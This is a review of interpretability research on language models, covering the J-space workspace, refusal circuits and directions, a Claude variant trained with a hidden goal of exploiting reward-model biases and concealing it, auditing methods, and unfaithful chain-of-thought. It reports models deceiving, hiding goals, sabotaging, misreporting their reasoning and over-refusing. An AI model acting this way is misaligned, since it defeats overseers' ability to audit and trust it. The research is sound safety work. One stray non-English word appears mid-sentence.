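Sonnet completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping its "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap made the intended new answer the most likely 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer. This matters because the result would be trivial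 if the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", as it might.

The method also works on rhymes. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model ended that line with "the coming fight". Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", as backward planning requires, though this is a single example.

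These swaps show that J-lens vectors matter, but other directions might matter just as much. To check, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without the lens, split it into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately.

| Test | Share of variance in the J-space | Success, J-space part | Success, remainder | Remainder, with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
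| Naming an item the model had been told to think of | 6–7% | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | about 10–15% | 61% | 28% | 6% |

Success in the naming test meant getting the new item into the top five outputs. In the two-step test, it meant making the new answer the top output. The last column is the most informative because it indicates that most of the remainder's effect also passes through the J-space.

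A shared format should also work for many questions. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps for months, animals and numbers. Only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Failures were most common where the lens had barely detected the original concept, so the model may represent some concepts in directions that don't match any single token.

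### Tasks that don't use the J-space

Some information in the J-space has no effect on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question that followed. Sonnet then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The model must use another representation of the language for writing.

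The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was about to output. In the strongest version of this ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. The model remained almost as good at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a text.

Anthropic's summary of the work lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. That is hard to reconcile with the results on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, where ablating the J-space lowered Sonnet's score well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The researchers call tasks that the model can still do after ablation "automatic", and suggest that independence from the J-space could define the word. If we accept that definition, the finding that automatic tasks bypass the J-space is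 true by definition, and we still can't predict which tasks will need it.

### Punctuation and the user's words

As in the rabbit couplet, the lens often reveals information at tokens with little meaning of their own. When Sonnet had to count the characters in each line of a text, "forty" appeared at the line break after a line of 40 characters. In another experiment, the model was told that researchers might have implanted a thought in it and was asked to report what it detected. "Elephant" ranked highly at a comma in the prompt, and the model's most likely answer was also "elephant". Injecting another concept into the user's message usually made the model report that concept instead.

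Some attention heads seem to specialise in moving this information between positions. The researchers ranked heads in the middle layers by how strongly and accurately they copy J-lens vectors, and selected the top 1%. Ablating these heads cut the rate of correct reports in the implanted-thought experiment from 0.54 to 0.09, while ablating random heads from the same layers did not lower it. On ordinary text, ablating the selected heads changed the top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

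Gurnee and colleagues also compared a production model with its base model. The base model already has a J-space, so pretraining is enough to create one, but further training changes its contents. In one prompt, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and says that the pain is gone. While the tuned model is still reading that sentence, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas in the base model it shows "pain", "now" and "feels". On nine prompts that mentioned a bereavement, words of sympathy also tended to appear earlier in the tuned model, although both models wrote similar replies.

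The researchers' tentative explanation is that a tuned model no longer has to predict the user's next word, so it can use those positions to prepare its reply. They haven't identified which components write this information, so we can't tell from this result whether tuning built new circuits or reused old ones.

They tested whether training can change behaviour through the J-space. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug and had to report on its progress. Training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating the J-lens vectors of 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On a second test, with hidden instructions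 to deceive a user, ablation reversed only part of the improvement.

### The comparison with consciousness

According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems through a shared workspace of limited capacity. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the J-space has several of the same functions, but take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. The swaps and ablations measure what certain vectors do, and their results would hold even if the theory were wrong about people.

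Some of the resemblance follows from the method. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's output, so they should also affect what the model can report. Their role in silent two-step reasoning is less expected. The model also differs clearly from the brain. The theory relies on recurrent loops in the brain, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers. The researchers also haven't shown that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems.

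Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses the company invited from outside experts. One is *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic while *Verbalizable Representations* was still changing, partly in response to these exchanges. Their commentary therefore draws on results that appeared after their first draft, but it is not a fully independent check. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experience.

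## How an assistant declines unknown facts and harmful requests

Developers train assistants to admit when they don't know a fact and to refuse requests that could lead to harm. Lindsey and colleagues traced both behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which, as on the Dallas prompt, capture only part of the computation. Because training targets these behaviours directly, their circuits should reveal more about tuning than the circuits for box prompts or indirect objects do.

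### Declining by default

Michael Batkin is an invented person. When Haiku is given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without a dialogue format, it continues with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. This is a reasonable guess, since such sentences nearly always end with the name of a sport. When a user asks which sport Batkin plays, the same model apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

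Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from the first token of the apology. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards an apology. In other texts, these features are active when an assistant questions the premise of a request or lacks the information to answer it.

Features that are active on Human/Assistant dialogues in general directly activate the "can't answer" features, so declining seems to be Haiku's default in any dialogue. A group of "unfamiliar name" features also activates the "can't answer" features. The tokens of Batkin's name and a general feature for first names both activate this group, so the model seems to treat any name as unfamiliar until something indicates otherwise.

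When Haiku is asked about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball".

Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose a "can't answer" feature is active when its inputs sum to more than 1:

| Person | Input from dialogue features | From unfamiliar-name features | From known-answer features | Sum | "Can't answer" |
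|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | active |
| Jordan | 2 | 0 | −4 | −2 | inactive |
| A half-familiar name | 2 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | inactive |

The last row shows the weakness of this design. A name the model recognises can suppress the default even if the model lacks the fact the user wants.

### A false citation

This appears to happen with Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher. When asked to name one of his papers, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the Haiku study, it responded that it couldn't name one with confidence.

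None of the known-answer features were active for Batson. Several features from the Jordan prompt were active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and they inhibited both the unfamiliar-name and the "can't answer" features. Once Haiku had started to answer, a well-known paper from the right field was a plausible guess.

The researchers tested the circuit by changing groups of features in Haiku itself:

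| Question about | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin | activate known-answer features | Haiku names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Batson | activate known-answer features | Haiku makes up an answer |
| Karpathy | strongly inhibit known-answer features | Haiku eventually declines |
| Jordan | inhibit known-answer features | Haiku sometimes answers "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
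| Jordan | activate unfamiliar-name features | Haiku does not decline |

Lindsey and colleagues hadn't expected the failure in the last row. The circuit could still produce it if the unfamiliar-name features are too weak to overcome the inhibition from the known-answer features. With the made-up numbers, Jordan's sum is −2, so the unfamiliar-name features would have to add more than 3.

A more serious problem is that the researchers had to change features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects. Yet replacing "Batkin" with "Jordan" in the question turns an apology into an answer while changing these features only by normal amounts. If these features alone determined the response, changes of a normal size should be enough. Other components must therefore contribute, and the researchers accept that they found only part of the mechanism.

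### Known-entity features in Gemma

Haiku's graphs come from the tuned model, so they can't show whether the known-entity features existed before tuning. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar features, found with sparse autoencoders trained on the base versions of Gemma 2 using pretraining text.

They asked the models to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and left out the rest. For each feature, they calculated how much more often it was active on one group than on the other. A feature active on 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 for players. To find features that worked across all four types of entity, they ranked features by their lowest score among the types.

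The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on unknown entities of all four types, including near misses such as "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men". The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles and the known-entity features less often.

They next used these features to steer the chat version of Gemma 2 2B as it responded to 100 questions about unknown entities. Increasing the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly every time. It even made the model decline to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Increasing the known-entity feature made the model decline slightly less often than it did without steering. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

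As in Haiku, the changes were large, at about twice the length of the residual stream vector. A change of that size could cause a refusal through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Ferrando and colleagues have better evidence from a test that didn't require such a large change. When they removed the unknown-entity direction from the chat model, it much less often replied that it didn't know, so the model does seem to use this direction in ordinary replies.

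These features also affect factual recall. In Gemma, early heads gather an entity's name at its last token, and later heads move the relevant attribute from there to the end of the prompt. The later heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. Increasing the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even when the entity was known. The feature's role in recall as well as in declining supports the researchers' view that chat tuning reused an existing mechanism.

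A model can recognise an entity without knowing the answer to a question about it. Ferrando and colleagues looked for a more specific signal in the chat models just before their replies, leaving out questions that the models declined. In an earlier Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, they found a feature that helped distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Given one of each, it would rank them correctly about 73% of the time. In ordinary text, the feature is active on statements such as that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. So the chat model has some information about its coming mistakes but fails to act on it. Haiku might have a similar signal for the Karpathy question, but the graph gives no direct evidence of one.

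Tuning seems to leave stored facts in place. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched activations from true statements into false ones and mapped which layers and tokens restored the answer "TRUE". The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its instruct version correlated at 0.98 or higher on seven sets of statements. The researchers had set every map value in the lower half of the range to zero, which probably makes high correlations easier to reach.

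Activations patched from the base model into the tuned one nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Evidently, the tuned model can still use the base model's representations and has added some that the base model can't use.

### Refusing a cleaning advertisement

Haiku will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but it refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because mixing them produces toxic chloramine gas. Neither substance alone leads to a refusal, so the model has to take the combination into account.

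Anthropic trained Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the graph back from "I". In outline, the path runs from the two substances to a general "harmful request" feature and then to the refusal. The first word is only a proxy for the decision to refuse, because tracing it doesn't show what determines the rest of the reply.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so the researchers also estimated how strongly features influence each other across prompts. They found features for particular kinds of harm, such as backdoors in computer hacking, upstream of a general harmful-request feature, and refusal features downstream of it in later layers. The harm-specific features were mostly active on ordinary text of the kind used in pretraining.

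They then made graphs for 200 varied harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench dataset and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Haiku refused and strongly connected to each other. The two main categories were features for specific harms and features that respond to many kinds of harmful request, typically in a Human/Assistant dialogue. The specific features sent positive input to the general ones. In one failure to refuse that the researchers studied, part of the mechanism ran through attention and was absent from the graph.

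When the researchers trained feature dictionaries only on pretraining text, the dictionaries contained very few refusal features. They therefore suggested that a model learns many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that tuning then connects these so that they activate general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal.

The sparse refusal features are weaker evidence for this than they seem. A dictionary learns only features active in its training text, and ordinary web pages contain few examples of assistants refusing requests, so the model could have refusal features that this text rarely activates. The result indicates where refusal features are active, but it doesn't establish when the model acquired them.

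### Refusals in base models

Base models often refuse harmful requests, which suggests that tuning doesn't create the link between harm and refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests, formatted as dialogues, to the base and chat versions of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Both refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

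To test whether the base and chat models refuse in the same way, the researchers used a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the residual stream makes a model more likely to refuse. Adding the chat models' directions to the base models raised refusals of harmful requests to over 88%. Kissane and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened an existing mechanism in Qwen and Gemma. That would be closer to the gating that Pandere and colleagues reported for context heads than to the creation of a new mechanism.

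In LLaMA 1, by contrast, tuning seems to have added or replaced part of the refusal mechanism. The base model refused about half of the harmful requests, often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Further tests suggested that no single direction controlled the base model's refusals.

One explanation is that newer base models were already trained on examples of assistants refusing. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 came out after ChatGPT, so their pretraining text may include its replies. In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan added that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, and that the data for Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, deliberately included instructions. Pretraining on such data overlaps with what people usually call tuning.

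This can't be the whole explanation, because the pretraining data for LLaMA 1 came almost entirely from before ChatGPT. The post also cites earlier findings by Qi and colleagues that base Llama 2, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2022, refuses too. In another test from the discussion, Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format. It refused all of them after an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, though many of these refusals were claims of incompetence.

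A description of the assistant can have a large effect on an untuned model, so some link from "assistant" and "harm" to refusal must exist before tuning. One reader suggested that base models refuse because assistants in their training text often do. The Human/Assistant features in Haiku could be a stronger version of this association, but nobody in the discussion looked for such features in Pythia.

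### Moving refusal directions between models

Kissane and colleagues mainly moved directions from chat models into base models. Du and colleagues tested the opposite transfer in Llama-3.1-8B, using Meta's instruct model and a model from the Tülu project that had only supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often each model refused harmless requests after the researchers added a refusal direction.

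| Model | No direction added | Base direction | Supervised model's direction | Instruct model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Supervised | 1% | 85% | 100% | – |
| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 98% | 100% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect on the instruct model and had very low cosine similarity with the refusal directions from both tuned models. The truthfulness direction, found in the same way from true and false statements, stayed nearly the same after tuning. Probes based on the base model's truthfulness direction classified statements in the tuned models about as accurately as the tuned models' own probes.

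Du and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the refusal direction and that the base model's direction generally doesn't transfer to either tuned model. The 85% in the table doesn't fit the second claim. On harmful requests, suppressing the base model's direction left the supervised model's refusals unchanged, but suppressing the supervised model's own direction lowered them only from 99% to 79%, so this test was unlikely to show a large effect for any direction.

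Two groups tuned the same base model on different data, so the supervised model isn't an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model. The rows therefore don't show supervised fine-tuning preserving the base direction and later training replacing it. This makes the 98% more interesting, because a direction from one group's tuning works almost perfectly in the other's model.

The two studies are compatible, because a tuned model's direction can work in the base model even if the base model's direction works poorly in the tuned one. Both studies included Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, and Du and colleagues report limited transfer from base to tuned versions of these models too. The base direction may transfer poorly because it mostly represents harmful content. The Llama base model refuses only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests probably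 reflects their subject more than any refusal. Yet adding this direction makes the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests, so the model already links harmful content to refusal.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the wiring hypothesis. Models learn to distinguish kinds of harm during pretraining and, at least in these models, some connection between harm and refusal also forms then. Tuning makes that connection far more reliable and changes how the model represents the decision whether to refuse.

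### Which features safety training changes

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on refusals and look for features that change. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, calling software tools and refusing harmful requests. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the study shows what additional safety training does to an assistant, not how a base model first learns to refuse.

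After safety training on 2,000 examples, the raw activations in layer 22, near the end of the model, still had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those from before training. The activations of sparse autoencoder features in the same layer had a similarity of only 0.71. A small change in the whole vector can still push many features across their thresholds.

Chopra then counted features that switched on or off, selecting the ten most affected features for each direction of change that stood out statistically. Safety training flipped 30 features in layer 7 and 10 in layer 22, so the counts reflect three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer. No other task flipped more features in the early layer than in the late one, and he concludes that safety training works unusually early in the network. However, the overall similarity of the features fell much further in layer 22 than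 in layer 7, even for safety training, which is evidence against his conclusion.

An automated judge labelled only two of the 30 flipped features in layer 7 as related to safety, and none in layer 22. This is consistent with tuning that changes the connections of harm features but not the features themselves. The method could also be picking up mostly side effects, since many of the flipped features in every task had nothing to do with the training. The hypothesis is about the connections from harm features to refusal features, but neither this study nor the two on refusal directions measured those connections before and after tuning.

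### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), where they found that one direction in each chat model they studied could both cause and prevent refusals. But in Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found that the outputs of refusal features fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which a single yes-or-no classifier wouldn't produce. They cite later work that describes the geometry of refusal as a cone, meaning a set of directions and all their positive mixtures.

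These findings can both be true. Suppose one feature responds to requests about weapons and writes (1, 0.5) to the residual stream, while another responds to requests about fraud and writes (1, −0.5). The model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 0.8. Adding the average of the two outputs, (1, 0), always causes a refusal, so an experimenter who tests only this direction will seem to find a single mechanism. But the model has two features with different triggers, and any weighted average of their outputs also causes a refusal.控制 refusal through one direction therefore doesn't imply that one component produces every refusal. The supervised model's 79% also suggests that one direction doesn't give full control in every model.

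Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, tested whether a general refusal direction predicts when models refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts, a setting where refusal can itself be a safety failure. They calculated the direction from ordinary harmful and harmless requests, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. It still predicted which disclosures the models would refuse. Given one refused disclosure and one that the model engaged with, it would rank them correctly 73 to 90% of the time in Phi-4-mini and 88 to 93% in Llama-3.1-8B, depending on the dataset.

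In both models, suppressing the direction nearly eliminated explicit refusals in response to the disclosures, so the direction contributes to these refusals. But the replies didn't become safer. An automated judge flagged problems such as inattention or inaccurate information more often in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and the models became less likely to acknowledge the risk of suicide. This fits work cited by Goel and colleagues suggesting that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

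Instructions written with clinicians worked better, lowering both refusals and flagged problems. They also reduced activity along the refusal direction. To test the effect of this reduction, the researchers gave Phi-4-mini the instructions but restored the missing activity. On posts from Reddit, refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, still well below the 35.3% without instructions. Only 3.7% of replies had flagged problems, compared with 44.7% without instructions. The reduced activity therefore explains some of the drop in refusals but hardly any of the improvement in the replies. In Llama-3.1-8B, restoring the activity did not bring the refusals back at all.

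## A hidden goal in a fine-tuned model

Developers train refusals openly, so researchers who study refusal circuits know roughly what to look for. A model could also learn a goal in training that nobody intended and that its replies don't reveal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by deliberately giving a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden goal, so that the correct answer was known.

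The model's hidden goal is to please the reward models used in preference training. A reward model is biased if it gives high scores to something people don't want. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such biases. The examples in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* include preferences for chocolate in recipes, whatever the dish, and for camelCase variable names in Python, where programmers normally write snake_case.

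### Practised biases and biases from reading

The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents, formatted as plain text as in pretraining, about a fictional Oxford study that describes the biases. They then used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach it to exploit most of the biases in its replies. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the goal when questioned. Hiding the goal fits the goal itself, because one of the biases in the documents is that reward models give very low scores to replies that admit to flaws in preference training.

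Marks and colleagues left some biases out of the fine-tuning, so the model had only read about them. These included a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem, and a preference for telling users to call 9-1-1 whenever a conversation touches on the law. As training on the other biases continued, the model added verses about its poems more often and became more likely to exploit new biases described in a prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general strategy of pleasing reward models rather than just a list of habits.

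Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used DPO instead of reinforcement learning, pairing replies that exploited many biases with replies that exploited few. After training, the model exploited both the practised and the held-out biases more often. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring replies alone generalised less well, so the tuning method seems to affect whether a model learns a general strategy.

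Concealment training also worked well in the replication. When a user asked why the model gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds, the model at first attributed this to biased reward models and cited the Oxford study. After concealment training, it replied that the format was simply a helpful way to express probabilities, and automated attempts to extract a confession failed almost every time.

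### Bias features in every dialogue

Lindsey and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on the original hidden-goal model. They used only pretraining text, which included the documents about the biases but no dialogues. One feature was active almost exclusively on passages that mentioned the Oxford study or its biases.

The researchers then gave the model 100 short questions and requests in a Human/Assistant format, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the format, it was active on only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. That exception makes some sense, since one of the biases concerns poems.

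Five other features also seemed related to the biases, though their meaning was less clear from text samples. Each was active on 19 to 100% of the dialogues and on at most 3% of the same prompts without the dialogue format. In the attribution graphs, features for Human/Assistant dialogues feed the bias features directly, much as they feed the "can't answer" features in ordinary Haiku.

This result is more convincing because the transcoder's training data contained no dialogues, so the transcoder can't have learned the feature as a general marker of dialogue. But the transcoder probably lacks features active only in dialogues. If the model has a feature for concealing its goal, for example, the graphs may well omit it.

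Lindsey and colleagues think that fine-tuning most likely created the link between dialogues and the bias features. Their test compares two formats in the finished model, so it doesn't show when the link formed. In the Llama replication, automated questioning could get a model trained only on the documents to reveal the objective, so some of the link may come from the documents. Running the same 100 prompts on a checkpoint from before fine-tuning would help to separate the effect of the documents from that of fine-tuning.

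### Inhibiting the bias features

To see whether the model uses these features, Lindsey and colleagues traced three biased replies and then inhibited the bias features:

| Behaviour | Practised in fine-tuning | Normal model | Bias features inhibited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a verse about the poem | no | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advises calling 9-1-1 | no | 42% | 6% |
| Advises voting | yes | 56% | 0% |
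| Names the best ingredient for soup | yes | "Chocolate" | "vegetables" |

In the poem example, the user asks for a one-line poem, and the model writes one, then adds a rhyme about writing it. The graph starts from "And", the first word of this addition. Bias features and poetry features together activate features for adding something to a text that seems finished, and these promote "And".

In one prompt, a user asks for top law schools. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the point where the model's list ends, and 49 recommended either voting or calling 9-1-1. When they inhibited the bias features, only three did. Fine-tuning had taught the model to recommend voting in political discussions, so here that advice had spread to a new subject.

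The same features therefore contribute to several behaviours that have little else in common. This is good evidence of a shared mechanism, especially for the two behaviours the model was not trained to show. Comparing the results with equally strong inhibition of unrelated features would strengthen this evidence, because strong interventions can disrupt an unusual reply for other reasons.

It is less clear that the mechanism amounts to a goal. The model might use the bias features because it has learned to seek high scores, or because it has learned that assistants behave as the documents describe. Inhibiting the features would have the same effect in both cases. However, the model also tends to exploit new biases described in a prompt, which favours the first explanation because the documents never mentioned them.

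### A separate path to chocolate

When a user asks for the best ingredient to put in a soup, in one word, the model answers "Chocolate". The bias features weakly promote this answer, both directly and through features for baking ingredients. Features unrelated to reward models or chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatics, provide most of the support by directly promoting the "chocolate" output. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning built a fixed preference for chocolate in any recipe and also strengthened the general bias circuit.

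Inhibiting the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Removing a weak path can change the answer if the top two logits are close. For example, if the direct path adds 4 to the logit of "chocolate" and the bias features add 1, "chocolate" has a logit of 5 and beats "vegetables" at 4.5. Without the bias features, "chocolate" drops to 4 and the answer becomes "vegetables", even though those features supplied only a fifth of the logit for "chocolate". Judging by the changed answer alone, one would have thought the bias features were the main cause.

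The chocolate case also suggests that removing a model's goal may not fully repair it. If training has made a behaviour independent of the features that first encouraged it, some of that behaviour could remain without them.

These paths look more like new connections between existing features than changes in the strength of old connections. Features for herbs now promote chocolate, and features for dialogue now activate a concept from the documents. But this is an inference from the fine-tuned model, because nobody has published matching graphs from before and after the fine-tuning.

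In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues examined their Llama model with a sparse autoencoder that others had trained on the ordinary Llama. One feature was active where the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places, quoting a country's population or recommending a film, and also on the documents about the biases. In the ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including text about machine learning. Training seems to have reused an existing feature for a new role, though the researchers only observed when it was active and knew which behaviours to look for.

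### Blind audits

Knowing the goal makes such a feature much easier to recognise, so Marks and colleagues also ran a blind audit, in which four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. VentureBeat reported that the three teams with access to the model's weights and samples of its training data all found the goal. The fourth team, which could only send prompts to the model, did not find it.

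The audit doesn't show how much of the success came from interpretability, because the successful teams also had the training data. Sparse autoencoders helped identify relevant features, but other methods took less effort. Concealment training had applied to the assistant's replies, so auditors could ask the model to write the user's next message instead. Sheshadri and colleagues report that this revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, while having the model continue a text about the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Neither method worked on their own Llama version after concealment training.

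Human teams can play this game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early hypothesis, but running many in parallel and combining their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the goal. The researchers developed the agents on this same model, so the success rates may be lower on other models.

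*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on a much wider range of cases. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It used a second model to write many openings, which the target model continued as plain text.

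Tools that read or changed activations did worse. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received weaker concealment training, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger concealment training. Sparse autoencoders added little overall. In one case they showed features for programming-contest problems in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

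The conditions differed from those of the earlier test with agents, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the original human audit, the autoencoder had been trained on the documents about the biases, so it had a good chance of learning a feature for them. AuditBench used ready-made autoencoders from the ordinary Llama. An auditor of a real model may not know which documents matter, so AuditBench is probably the more realistic test in this respect. However, it did not include attribution graphs, so its results concern features more than circuits.

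Newer tools may do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test of the method on the hidden-goal Haiku. According to MindStudio's *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, an auditor found the goal 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

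Researchers planted all of these goals and behaviours. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's representations, so a problem that emerged gradually in ordinary training could be harder to find. The hidden-goal model is an especially easy case because its training documents group all 52 biases under one named study. A goal that no document described might not be represented by one feature that researchers could label.

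### System cards

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it published a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. The card lists attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features among the methods Anthropic tried as practical tools in its alignment assessment, and describes this use as experimental.

*White-Box Interpretability* explains that Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activations about two thirds of the way through a post-training snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview. Using a post-training snapshot avoids the mismatch that comes with an autoencoder trained on a base model. Researchers then used gradients to estimate which features affected the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, also cites interpretability analyses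 in discussing reckless or destructive actions that Mythos 5 sometimes takes in pursuit of a user's goals.

These methods can help explain a suspicious action that auditors have already noticed. Ruling out a hidden goal is much harder, and a released model has no planted goal to check the labels against. Lindsey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their method was very likely to miss important computations, so an audit that found nothing should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

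Audits before release also rely heavily on behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, mostly by reading the most suspicious transcripts. The agent's summary flagged only one of the three saboteurs. None of the three was trained to hide its sabotage, so the test was easier in that respect than Marks and colleagues' test.

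## Written reasoning and what reasoning training adds

Marks and colleagues trained their model to hide its reasons, but a model can also misdescribe its steps without such training. Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Developers read it to check how a model reached its answer. This check works only if the text matches what the network computed.

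### Three answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare the written steps in three of Haiku's answers with the model's computation. One problem required the square root of 0.64. According to the graph, Haiku did compute the square root of 64, so the written step was faithful, meaning that it described what the model did.

Another problem required cos(23423), which Haiku can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, so Haiku seems to have guessed. The researchers call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out that their method missed a computation. For example, Haiku might favour certain digits because the cosine of a random angle is most often close to 1 or −1.

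The last problem asked Haiku to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user added that they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. In the graph, features for "4" and "5" lead to features for dividing 4 by 5, and these promote "8" as the next digit. Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to a cosine of about 0.8, then multiplied by 5 as if it had worked forwards. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

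In a test of the backward path, inhibiting each group of features weakened the groups further along it. Inhibiting the features for "4", "5" or division by 5 moved the answer away from 0.8.

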